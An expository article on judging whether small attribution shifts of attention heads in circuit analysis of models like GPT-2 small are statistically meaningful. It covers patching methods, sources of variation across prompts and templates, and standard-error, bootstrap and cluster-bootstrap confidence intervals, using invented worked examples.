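# Statistical Significance of Small Attribution Shifts in Attention-Head Circuit Analysis

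## What an attribution shift measures

Circuit analysis is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms of its internal parts. An analyst picks one narrow behaviour of a language model, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and looks for a small subset of components, called the circuit, that carries it out. Much of the evidence is a score for each component. To compute the scores, the analyst runs the model on two nearly identical prompts and works out how much of the difference in output to credit to each component. A few components score high, but most score close to zero, and the analyst can't tell from the scores alone which of the small ones would recur on new prompts.

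Small scores can matter. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and tests whether the circuit needs each head. Removing any one head changed the model's score on the task by at least 1% of its original value, once the researchers had also removed a suitable set of other heads. They noted that some individual contributions were small. One percent of the original score is about 0.04 logits, a unit explained below. An effect of that size could reflect a mechanism or the particular sentences used in the test.

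### Heads and the residual stream

A model like GPT-2 processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. Each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a running sum. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. At the end, the model compares the final vector with one "unembedding" vector per vocabulary item to produce the logits.

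Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of information from them, transforms it and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer run independently and that their outputs add together, so it is reasonable to attribute a share of an effect to one head. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Its layers also contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately.

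### A prompt pair

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They generated their sentences from 15 templates, fixed frames that a program fills with different names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

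A sentence like this can serve as a clean prompt, one that elicits the behaviour. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a matching corrupted prompt, in which Mary is the giver and John is the right answer. The two sentences form a prompt pair. They have the same grammar, shop and drink, so the parts of the model that detect English or predict that a name comes next should behave much the same on both. They differ only in who gave something to whom.

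The logit difference is the Mary logit minus the John logit in both runs, so it is positive on the clean prompt and usually negative on the corrupted one. The clean-to-corrupted gap is the distance between these two values. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that a constant term in GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, a third of a total logit difference of about 3. That term is present in both runs, so subtracting one run from the other removes it from the gap.

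Logits are a better unit here than probabilities because they are close to additive in the residual stream, so the same contribution gets about the same score each time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A head that did the same thing on every prompt would therefore get erratic scores if they were measured in probabilities.

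The choice of corrupted prompt determines what a score can detect. Swapping the giver's name, as above, traces both the identity and the position of the indirect object. Reversing the two names in the opening clause while keeping the giver the same traces only position. Replacing all the names with three unrelated ones removes the repeated name, so the scores also detect heads that respond to repetition. A head can therefore have a large shift under one corruption and none under another, and a shift of zero means only that the head did not respond to that change.

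### Three quantities that share a name

The attribution shift of a head is the part of the gap that an analyst credits to that head. The shift is positive if the head pushes towards the correct answer on the clean prompt. Researchers calculate it in three ways. Here x is the clean prompt of a pair, x′ is the corrupted one, h(x) is the vector that head h adds to the residual stream, and L(x) is the logit difference.

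The simplest version is the change in the head's direct contribution to the logits:

direct = [h(x) − h(x′)] · u

Here u is the unembedding vector of the correct name minus that of the wrong name, and the dot product measures how far the head's output at the last position points towards the correct name and away from the wrong one. GPT-2 small rescales the residual stream (layer normalisation) just before it computes the logits, so a strict version divides each run's term by that run's scale. With this scaling, the direct contributions of all components, including the MLPs and the initial token encodings, add up to the whole gap. Wang and colleagues left the rescaling out of their dot products after finding that approximate corrections were complicated and gave similar results.

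Activation patching is an experiment on the running model. The procedure in Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, takes three runs: one on the clean prompt, saving the activations; one on the corrupted prompt; and a second one on the corrupted prompt in which the clean output of a single head overwrites the corrupted one. The score is the recovery in logit difference:

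patching = L(x′ with h(x) in place of h(x′)) − L(x′)

Zhang and Nanda divide this by the gap, so that 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. The example later in this section uses logits.

Attribution patching estimates the same effect from a gradient:

gradient estimate = [h(x) − h(x′)] · g

The vector g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the head's output, which Nanda computes on the corrupted prompt. Attribution patching takes much less compute than activation patching, which needs a separate run for every head, or 14,400 patched runs for 144 heads on 100 pairs. Attribution patching covers all the heads with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, or 300 passes in total. Nanda found that the estimate works well for head outputs but badly for large activations such as the whole residual stream.

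The first and third formulas differ only in the vector that multiplies the head's change in output. The vector u covers the direct path from the head to the logits, while g also includes every path through later components and the head's output at earlier positions. The direct contribution therefore differs from the other two measures whenever a head works through other heads. For example, in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the output, and "S-inhibition" heads in earlier layers, which steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads have little direct effect on the logits, but the answer depends on them.

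Compensation produces the opposite mismatch. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads changed their behaviour and took over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backup components replaced about 0.7 of the damaged component's contribution. At that rate, removing a head with a direct contribution of 0.13 logits would have an effect of only about 0.04 logits. A small patching effect can therefore come from a head that normally makes a fairly large contribution.

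Zhang and Nanda found this kind of imbalance when they swept over all heads, averaging effects over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect of all heads. Using name-swapped prompts and measuring the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers.

Activation patching and its gradient estimate mostly agree on attention heads. But Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) showed in *AtP* that the estimate can be far too small, for instance when a head's attention weights have saturated or when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

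### Noising and denoising

The patching formula above puts clean activations into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. The reverse, noising, puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures the damage:

noising effect = L(x) − L(x with h(x′) in place of h(x))

If the model were linear, noising, denoising and the gradient estimate would all give the same number. Because it is nonlinear, they can differ, and Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how much noising and denoising can disagree. Suppose a component C produces the right output only if components A and B are both intact, as in an AND gate. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of the two, as in an OR gate, denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising either one has no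 effect because the other still works. Roughly, noising finds which components are necessary and denoising finds which are sufficient. Heads that depend on each other in series resemble the AND gate, and a name mover with its backups resembles the OR gate.

Denoising can mislead in two further ways. First, a clean activation from a late layer already contains the effects of every clean component upstream, so a late head can restore the answer on its own even if the model computed it elsewhere. Second, with a symmetric pair, the logit difference runs from −v on the corrupted prompt to +v on the clean one. Nanda observes that setting all the logits to zero brings the difference to 0, which counts as recovering half the gap. A patch that merely damages the model can therefore appear to help, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits of the two answers separately.

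A report of a small shift should therefore state which patching direction produced it. Sign conventions also vary. Kramár and colleagues use noising and subtract the clean value from the patched one, so a helpful head has a negative effect in their work but a positive one in all the formulas here.

### Heads and edges

Many circuit methods score edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small feeds the 132 heads in later layers, each with three inputs (its queries, keys and values), which makes 396 edges, not counting those to the MLPs and the logits. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the gradient formula to each edge, take the absolute value, average over prompt pairs and keep the edges with the highest scores. On a small model that completes Python documentation,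 the edge scores matched the results of activation patching only weakly (R² = 0.27).

Under the gradient formula, a head's score is the sum of the signed scores of all the edges leaving it. A head with a shift near zero may therefore have one edge that helps and another that hurts by nearly the same amount. Scoring each edge separately reveals this cancellation, but it produces many more numbers to test, most of them small.

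### From one pair to an average

The symbol d(h,i) denotes the shift of head h on pair i, measured by whichever of the three quantities the analyst has chosen. For a fixed pair and a fixed model, d(h,i) has no sampling error, because repeating the computation gives the same answer. The uncertainty comes from the pairs. The analyst wants to learn about a distribution of sentences like the one about Mary, John and a drink, but has only a sample from it.

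Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, spell this out. They treat a component's score as a random variable that takes a new value with each prompt pair. The target is its expected value over the whole distribution, and the usual estimate is the average over the n pairs in hand:

mean shift of head h = [d(h,1) + d(h,2) + … + d(h,n)] / n

The spread of the individual shifts also matters. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. It is the typical distance of a value from the mean (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance).

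### Three heads

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst has 100 prompt pairs, 10 from each of 10 templates. The clean-to-corrupted gap averages 4.0 logits. The analyst measures d(h,i) by activation patching in the noising direction and gets the following results for three of the heads.

| Head | Mean shift (logits) | Standard deviation over pairs | Share of the gap | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
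| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 20% | Positive on nearly all pairs |
| B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1% | Scattered around the mean, no template effect |
| C | 0.04 | 0.12 | 1% | 0.40 on all 10 pairs of one template, 0 on the other 90 |

Head A is there for comparison. Its mean is large next to its spread, and few analysts would leave it out of the circuit.

Heads B and C have the same mean shift, so a ranking by mean places them together, but their individual shifts are very different. If B's values follow a bell curve, about 58 of its 100 shifts are positive and 42 negative, and on a typical pair the scatter is several times the size of the mean. C contributes 0.40 logits, a tenth of the gap, every time on one sentence frame and nothing on the other nine. (A real head would not give exact zeros, but they make the pattern easier to follow.) C has the smaller standard deviation, even though its whole effect comes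 from one frame.

Switching to absolute values would break the tie between B and C but wouldn't help much. Kramár and colleagues, like Syed and colleagues, average the absolute size of the gradient estimates so that positive and negative effects on different pairs cannot cancel. With this rule, C stays at 0.04 and B rises to about 0.16. But a head with the same scatter as B and a true mean of exactly zero would also score about 0.16, so the absolute score of a head like B mostly measures scatter.

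Statisticians usually begin with a null hypothesis, a statement of no effect (or no interesting effect) against which they test the data. Here, the null hypothesis might be that the head's mean shift over all sentences of this kind is zero. They then compute a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. It is unclear whether B or C has a real effect. B's shifts vary so much that another sample of 100 pairs might not give a mean near 0.04. C's ten identical shifts all come from a single template, so they may amount to one piece of evidence rather than ten.

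## Why a head's shift varies between prompts

A head's shift on a given prompt pair is the same every time, apart from rounding, so all the variation comes from the choice of prompts. The analyst could have chosen prompts with other names, another errand or another sentence frame.

### The average that a sample estimates

The distribution that Méloux and colleagues average over is a joint one, covering the corrupted prompts as well as the clean ones:

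μ(h) = average of d(h; x, x′) over all prompt pairs (x, x′) in D

The analyst has to specify D, the distribution of pairs, by choosing the names, the templates and their frequencies, and the rule for making a corrupted prompt. Changing any of these can change a head's true mean even though the model stays the same. Head C, for example, responds to only one template. If D consists of the ten templates in the sample, in equal shares, C's true mean is 0.04. If D has a hundred equally common templates, including that one, C's true mean is 0.004. If the analyst cares only about that one template, it is 0.40.

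It helps to split each shift into parts:

d(h,i) = μ(h) + template effect + word effect

The template effect is the difference between the head's average on that template and its overall average, and the word effect is whatever remains within the template. When the templates have equal numbers of pairs, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the variance between templates and the variance within them. Head B has no template effect, so all of its variance of 0.04 comes from the choice of words. Head C has a variance of 0.0144, all of it between templates. Adding new names to the old templates would make the estimate of B's mean more precise but would provide no more information about C, and a standard error for C has to account for that.

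### Words and templates

Word choice can change the result of a circuit analysis even when the task stays fixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. They sorted the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data. They extracted circuits from five Pythia models with ACDC, an automated method that removes edges that barely affect the output. They ran three extractions per model for each band and for a mixed control, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, and rarer tokens gave larger ones.

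These differences didn't seem to reflect different computations. Edges that ACDC selected for only one band also helped on the others, and in every model but the smallest, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues suggest that several sets of edges can do the same job, and that small differences in token frequency determine which set ACDC selects. But their test could have missed very small specialised effects. It had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model.

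Templates have a stronger effect. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took 1,000 prompts for a single task, written in different templates, and found a circuit separately for each prompt. On subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb, the templates fell into two groups in GPT-2 small. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. They also found template dependence in Pythia-160M, and on indirect object identification and the "greater-than" task, where the model completes a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The separation was less clean for greater-than, where most circuits formed a continuum.

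In one case, the difference between two prompts' circuits was enough to make the model favour the wrong verb form. Wu and colleagues took the circuit for a prompt beginning "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong one. With the first prompt's circuit, the difference was −0.22. The two circuits shared only about 13% of their combined edges. This is a single pair of prompts, and the reverse swap did much less damage.

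In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a different method, which traces the earlier signals that cause each head to attend where it does. The method needs only one run per prompt and no corrupted prompts, so a badly chosen corruption can't explain the result. They varied the order of the two names in the indirect object task and used 15 wordings. The circuits formed clusters, which Makou and colleagues describe as "prompt families". GPT-2 small had one cluster for each name order and no clear grouping by wording, while Pythia-160M had many smaller clusters that followed the wording.

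The same head can also use different information in different clusters. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9) is a name mover, and Franco and colleagues found that its incoming signals differed markedly between the two name orders. When the correct name came second, four heads marked it as the second item of a pair. When it came first, the model relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and the researchers call them suggestive. If they are right, an upstream head that marks only second items would look much like head C, contributing steadily on some prompts and little on the rest.

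Wu and colleagues may go too far in concluding that finding one complete circuit for a task might be impossible because the task can be phrased in endlessly many ways. Makou and colleagues showed that circuits can look different yet be interchangeable in use, although their study varied words rather than templates. Méloux and colleagues also found that rewording prompts changed the selected circuit less, on average, than resampling the data did. For a single head, the narrower implication is that a mean shift over mixed templates can be accurate without matching the head's shift on any one template.

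### Opposite signs

A small mean shift can also result from two large effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a head adds 0.40 logits when the correct name comes first in the sentence and subtracts 0.32 when it comes second. In a sample with equal numbers of each, its mean shift is 0.04, the same as B's and C's, even though the head has a large effect in both cases.

Its mean also depends heavily on the mix of prompts. If 60% of the prompts put the correct name first, the mean rises to about 0.11. If only 40% do, it falls to about −0.03 and the head appears to hurt. Plotting the shifts separately for each name order would reveal the pattern. Such a pattern is harder to find when it depends on a property the analyst didn't record, such as how common a name is. The scatter of a head like B could contain one.

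### The corrupted prompt

Corrupted prompts also add variation, even when a strict rule governs how they are made. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), each corrupted prompt is a minimal edit of the clean one that removes the deciding cue and keeps the same number of tokens. For the indirect object task, Wu and colleagues replace the giver's name with a third name. Each spare name gives a different corrupted prompt for the same clean one, and a head's shift can differ between them.

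The corruption rule also affects the size of the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences. Swapping the giver's name changes the sign of the logit difference. If the rule instead inserts a third name, neither original name is repeated, so the corrupted logit difference should be close to zero and the gap roughly half as large. A shift of 0.04 logits under one rule is therefore not directly comparable with 0.04 under the other.

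Some analysts corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors that encode its tokens. Méloux and colleagues varied the strength of this noise from 0.01 to 5 and found that the selected circuit changed with it. In GPT-2 small, the overlap was least consistent at a strength of about 0.2. They point out that changing the strength changes the question, since a component may respond to large disturbances but not to small ones. Collecting more prompts at one strength improves the estimate only for that strength.

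### Token positions

A head produces an output at every token position, and the gradient formula adds up the contributions from all of them, so positive and negative contributions can cancel within a single prompt. Suppose a head contributes +0.50 logits at one position and −0.46 at another, for a net shift of 0.04. If the positive contribution varies by 10% in either direction from prompt to prompt, the net shift ranges from −0.01 to 0.09, a variation of 125% in either direction.

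In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that cancellation between positions changed the top of the edge ranking far more than a change of prompts did, using the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges once by adding up the scores across positions and then taking absolute values, and once by taking absolute values first, which prevents cancellation. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%. When they applied the same ranking method to three different subsets of the data, the lists differed by only 3.9%.

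Adding up an edge's scores across positions can also inflate its total, so an edge with a slight effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. When Haklay and colleagues compared the summed absolute scores with each edge's largest score at any one position, the top 1% of edges differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% in the control.

They solve this by keeping a separate score for each position. This is simple when every prompt has the same length and structure, but in mixed templates the tenth token may be a name in one sentence and a verb in the next. They therefore label stretches of text by role, such as "subject", and average over prompts within each role. When a head's total shift is small, this breakdown shows whether the head has little effect everywhere or has two effects that offset each other. The total is correct in either case, because patching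 the head at all positions at once does have a small net effect.

### Gradient error

Attribution patching adds an error that varies between prompts, because the model's response to a change in a head's output is closer to linear on some prompts than on others. This error matters most for small shifts. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares the gradient estimate with full activation patching for the heads of Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small. The Pearson correlation was 0.983, and the two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads, but the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the heads, was 0.60. A few heads with large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation almost on their own, whereas a rank correlation gives every head equal weight. Since the methods agreed on nearly all the top heads, most of the disagreement about order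 must be among the weaker ones.

A common refinement is EAP-IG, which divides the path from the corrupted input to the clean one into steps and averages the gradient over them. Wu and colleagues argue that it weights the steps badly. For one number in an edge's activation, the two formulas are:

EAP-IG score = total change in activation × average gradient over the steps

conductance score = sum over steps of (change in activation during the step × gradient at that step)

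If most of the change in activation happens during a few steps, the gradients at those steps should count for more, and only the conductance formula weights them this way. Wu and colleagues construct an example in which one branch of a computation has two-thirds of the effect of another but gets the higher EAP-IG score. In their experiments, circuits chosen by conductance were at least as stable under resampling as those chosen by EAP-IG, and often more stable. Some of the apparent variation between prompts therefore comes from the scoring method, and a better method would remove it.

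### How large the variation is

Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge effects by patching each edge on each prompt pair, to separate the model's own variation from gradient error. This takes two forward passes per edge, or about 65,000 per prompt pair for the 32,491 edges in their GPT-2 small setup. The standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often close to half its mean. For scores computed with the gradient formula of Syed and colleagues, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

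Their paper is inconsistent about which tasks this covers. In the main text, they say they restricted the exact computation to indirect object identification, but the caption of the accompanying figure names the greater-than task. An appendix has a matching figure for indirect object identification, and the discussion of limitations lists both tasks. They most likely ran it on both, in GPT-2 small only.

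The ratio they report is the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation / |mean|

If the scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of prompts give a score with the opposite sign to the mean when the CV is 0.5, and about 16% do when it is 1. Head A's CV is about 0.6, head C's is 3 and head B's is 5.

Méloux and colleagues interpret the higher CV of the gradient scores as noise that the approximation adds. But they also report that the gradient scores generally had a smaller standard deviation and a smaller mean than the exact ones. The CV rose because the mean shrank proportionally more than the standard deviation. A gradient that is accurate on some prompts and far too small on others could produce this pattern, and averaging over more prompts would not correct the resulting bias.

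The CV is also a poor guide to small shifts, because it grows without limit as the mean approaches zero. With a standard deviation of 0.20 logits, a head has a CV of 0.5 if its mean shift is 0.40 logits, but a CV of 5 if its mean is 0.04. At a mean of exactly zero, the CV is undefined. Most components have attribution scores near zero. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the middle half of all attribution scores lay within 0.0003 of zero under denoising, while the largest reached about 1.2.

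The estimated CV is unstable for such components. Another 100 pairs could easily give head B a mean of 0.02 instead of 0.04, which would double its CV to 10 without any change in how the head behaves. For small shifts, reporting the mean and standard deviation separately, in logits, is more informative.

### Dividing by a small gap

Dividing by the clean-to-corrupted gap creates a similar problem. Wu and colleagues studied it for whole circuits, using a measure called unfaithfulness:

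unfaithfulness = |1 − (gap with only the circuit active) / (gap in the full model)|

When the circuit is run, everything outside it keeps its corrupted values. A perfect circuit scores 0. On one agreement prompt, a circuit of about 826 edges scored around 20, while most prompts with the same template scored low. The researchers had selected that circuit for that prompt alone, so averaging over other prompts couldn't have caused the high score.

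They argue that such extreme scores are largely benign. Prompts with a small gap tended to have worse unfaithfulness but a smaller absolute difference between the circuit's output and the full model's. The extreme scores come from dividing an ordinary error by a number close to zero. If the circuit's output is off by 0.4 and the full gap is 0.02, the unfaithfulness is 20.

Wu and colleagues also propose a reason why a circuit with a fixed number of edges captures a smaller share of the behaviour when the gap is small. In what they call selective contribution scaling, the most important edges contribute much more on prompts with a larger gap, while the minor edges contribute only a little more. For example, the main edges might contribute 0.6 logits and the minor ones 0.4 on a prompt with a gap of 1.0, but 5.4 and 0.6 on a prompt with a gap of 6.0. A circuit of only the main edges would then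 have an unfaithfulness of 0.4 on the first prompt and 0.1 on the second, even though its absolute error is larger on the second.

The evidence for this account is mostly rank correlations, checked across three tasks and two models, and there are exceptions. On the greater-than task, the absolute error first rose with the gap and then fell, so the researchers excluded the prompts with the largest gaps from that check. "Benign" applies only to the extreme scores on individual prompts, and Wu and colleagues regard the dependence on templates as a real obstacle.

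The same division can distort the score of a single head. Suppose a head has a shift of 0.04 logits on each of two prompt pairs, with gaps of 7.9 and 0.1. Its share of the gap is about 0.5% on the first pair and 40% on the second, which averages to about 20%, as large as head A's share. Dividing the total shift by the total gap instead gives 0.08 / 8.0, or 1%. Wu and colleagues recommend this second method for circuits because it stops a few prompts with tiny gaps from dominating the result.

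## Standard errors and bootstrap confidence intervals

Another sample of 100 pairs would give each head a slightly different mean shift. The standard error estimates how different: it is the typical distance between a sample mean and the true mean μ(h). The formula rests on the fact that the variances of independent draws add up. If one shift has standard deviation s, the sum of n independent shifts has variance n × s². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n², which leaves s²/n, and the standard error is the square root of that:

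SE = s / √n

The standard error is 0.50 / √100 = 0.05 logits for head A and 0.20 / √100 = 0.02 logits for head B. The same formula gives 0.012 logits for head C, the smallest of the three, but it doesn't apply there because C's pairs are not independent.

With a large sample, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true mean in 95% of samples. A's interval runs from 0.70 to 0.90, and B's runs from 0.001 to 0.079 and only just excludes zero. Halving B's standard error would take four times as many pairs.

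### What pairing gains

Every shift is a difference between two measurements on the same prompt pair, such as the logit differences of the clean and patched runs. An analyst could ignore the pairing and treat the two sets of measurements as separate samples. The mean shift would be the same, but its standard error would not:

separate samples: SE = √[(s₁² + s₂²) / n]

paired: SE = √[(s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁ s₂) / n]

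Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of measurements, and r is the correlation between them. Suppose the logit difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts in both runs. Treating the measurements as separate samples gives a standard error of 0.21 logits, so B's shift of 0.04 is too small to distinguish from noise. B's paired standard error is 0.02, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99. This high correlation is plausible because the two runs process the same sentence and differ directly in only one head's output. With unrelated prompts in the two conditions, the analyst would need about 11,000 prompts in each to get the same standard error.

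Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formulas for comparing two language models on the same questions, where the correlation is usually lower. At a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

### The bootstrap step by step

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain mean of many independent scores, since the formula already works. It is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as a median or the total shift divided by the total gap, and for prompts that come in groups. The procedure that Hesterberg (2014) describes in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* looks like this when applied to attribution shifts:

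1. Compute d(h,i) for every head and pair, and save the table. With 144 heads and 100 pairs, it has 14,400 entries.
2. Draw 100 pairs from the 100 at random, with replacement. Some pairs come up more than once, and about 37 don't come up at all.
3. Average the saved shifts of the drawn pairs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000.
5. Sort the 10,000 means. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95% percentile interval.

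Only the first step runs the model, but the analyst must save a score for each pair. Code that keeps only a running average discards these scores. All of a pair's measurements must also be redrawn together. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* does this by using the same redrawn indices for the clean, ablated and patched results.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, measured how much setting a head's output to zero lowered GPT-2 small's log-probability of the right answer on a copying task. The average drop for five selected heads was 0.412 nats (natural-log units) over 100 examples, with a percentile bootstrap interval of 0.353 to 0.474 from 2,000 resamples. The interval covers uncertainty about the examples but treats the choice of heads as fixed.

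The number of resamples affects a different kind of error from the number of pairs. The bootstrap means centre on the sample mean, not the true mean, so extra resamples can't correct an unlucky sample. They only reduce simulation error, the random difference between one bootstrap run and the next. For the average of r bootstrap means, Hesterberg gives this as:

simulation error = (standard deviation of the bootstrap means) / √r

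For head B with 10,000 resamples, the simulation error is 0.0002 logits, a hundredth of the standard error. Estimating the ends of the interval takes more resamples than estimating its centre. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, and calculates that about 15,000 give a 95% chance that the proportion beyond one end, nominally 2.5%, is between 2.25% and 2.75%.

### Few prompts and skewed shifts

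Percentile intervals are too narrow in small samples because the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n) and the intervals don't account for uncertainty in that standard error. Hesterberg calculates that, for bell-shaped data, an interval with these two faults misses the true mean on each side 4.8% of the time with 10 observations and 2.8% of the time with 80, instead of 2.5%.

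Skewness is harder to deal with. Suppose a head adds 0.40 logits on one pair in ten, at random, and nothing on the rest. If a sample happens to contain few of the large shifts, its mean and standard deviation are both too low. The confidence interval is then too low and too narrow, so it misses the true mean more often than it should. A good interval for such data extends further above the sample mean than below it.

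The studentised bootstrap, or bootstrap t, takes this into account by measuring each resample's error in units of that resample's own standard error:

t* = (resample mean − sample mean) / (resample SE)

If q(low) and q(high) are the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the t* values, the interval runs from mean − q(high) × SE to mean − q(low) × SE. The bias-corrected and accelerated interval (BCa) instead keeps the ordinary bootstrap means but changes which percentiles to read off. The change depends on how many bootstrap means fall below the sample mean and on the skewness of the data. For a sample of 100 independent pairs, ten of them with a shift of 0.40 and the rest with zero, the methods give:

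| Method | 95% interval (logits) |
|---|---|
| Mean ± 1.98 SE | 0.016 to 0.064 |
| Percentile | 0.020 to 0.064 |
| Studentised | 0.020 to 0.068 |
| BCa (ties count as half) | 0.020 to 0.068 |

The methods give slightly different intervals here, which matters when an interval ends near a cut-off. In Hesterberg's simulations with a strongly skewed (exponential) distribution, the studentised interval needed about 100 observations for its miss rate on each side to come within a tenth of the intended 2.5%. The percentile interval needed about 2,400, and the ordinary formula about 5,000. For bell-shaped shifts like B's, all the methods give nearly the same interval at n = 100. BCa doesn't correct for intervals being too narrow in small samples, so it doesn't solve the problem of having few prompts.

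The studentised interval can also be unreliable when some resamples have a standard error close to zero. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) bootstrapped a regression on 20 test items. One effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples and a p-value of 0.025 under the standard formula, but the studentised bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.18. This happened because a small fraction of resamples had almost no variation in the outcome, which made the standard errors unstable.

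Bootstrap intervals for ratios are often lopsided. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared how much of a behaviour two groups of attention heads could restore. In one model the ratio between the groups was 22, with a bootstrap interval from 8 to 66, which a symmetric interval would describe poorly. A head's share of the gap is also a ratio, so the analyst should recompute both the total shift and the total gap in every resample.

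### Redrawing templates

Head C has the same list of shifts as the skewed head above, but its ten shifts of 0.40 all come from one template. Resampling individual pairs does not account for this. Most resamples contain 5 to 16 draws from those ten pairs, so the interval is again about 0.02 to 0.064.

A cluster bootstrap resamples whole groups. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the groups are people who each wrote several texts, and each time a person is drawn, all of their texts are included. For C, the analyst draws ten templates with replacement and keeps all ten pairs from each. The resample mean is then 0.04 times the number of times the responsive template is drawn. About 35% of resamples don't include that template and have a mean of zero, and the 95% interval is 0 to 0.12.

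The standard error changes just as much when the units are templates instead of pairs. Of C's ten template means, one is 0.40 and nine are zero, so their standard deviation is 0.126. Dividing that by √10 gives a standard error of 0.04. The ratio of C's mean to its standard error falls from 3.3 to 1.0.

Clustered standard errors do this calculation without first averaging within templates, so they also work when templates have different numbers of pairs. Apart from a negligible difference in a divisor, Miller's version is:

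clustered SE = √(S₁² + S₂² + … + S_k²) / n

Each S is the sum of the deviations within one template, where a pair's deviation is its shift minus the overall mean, and k is the number of templates. If the deviations within a template are unrelated, they partly cancel and the result is close to s/√n. If they all have the same sign, S is large. For C, S is 3.6 for the responsive template and −0.4 for each of the others, which gives 0.038. Multiplying by √(10/9) to correct for having only ten templates raises this to 0.04.

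Most real data fall between B and C. With m pairs per template and a correlation of ρ between shifts from the same template, clustering multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Miller found that clustering made the standard error 1.88 times as large on a maths test that asks each question in ten languages, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large. The effect can also be small, as in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), where resampling groups of six related comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons, and the ranking of models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

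The right unit depends on which prompts the analyst wants to draw conclusions about. Hesterberg's general rule is to redraw data in the way the original sample was drawn, and for head C there are at least three possibilities:

- The ten templates, in equal shares, are the whole of D. The analyst should keep all ten and redraw pairs only within each. C's shift never varies within a template, so its mean is 0.04 in every resample.
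- Each pair gets one of the ten templates at random. Redrawing pairs is then correct, and the interval is 0.02 to 0.064.
- The ten templates are a sample from a larger set. The analyst should redraw templates, which gives 0 to 0.12.

A claim about indirect object identification in general is of the third kind. If D has a hundred templates, C's true mean is 0.004. The interval from redrawing templates includes that value, but the interval from redrawing pairs doesn't.

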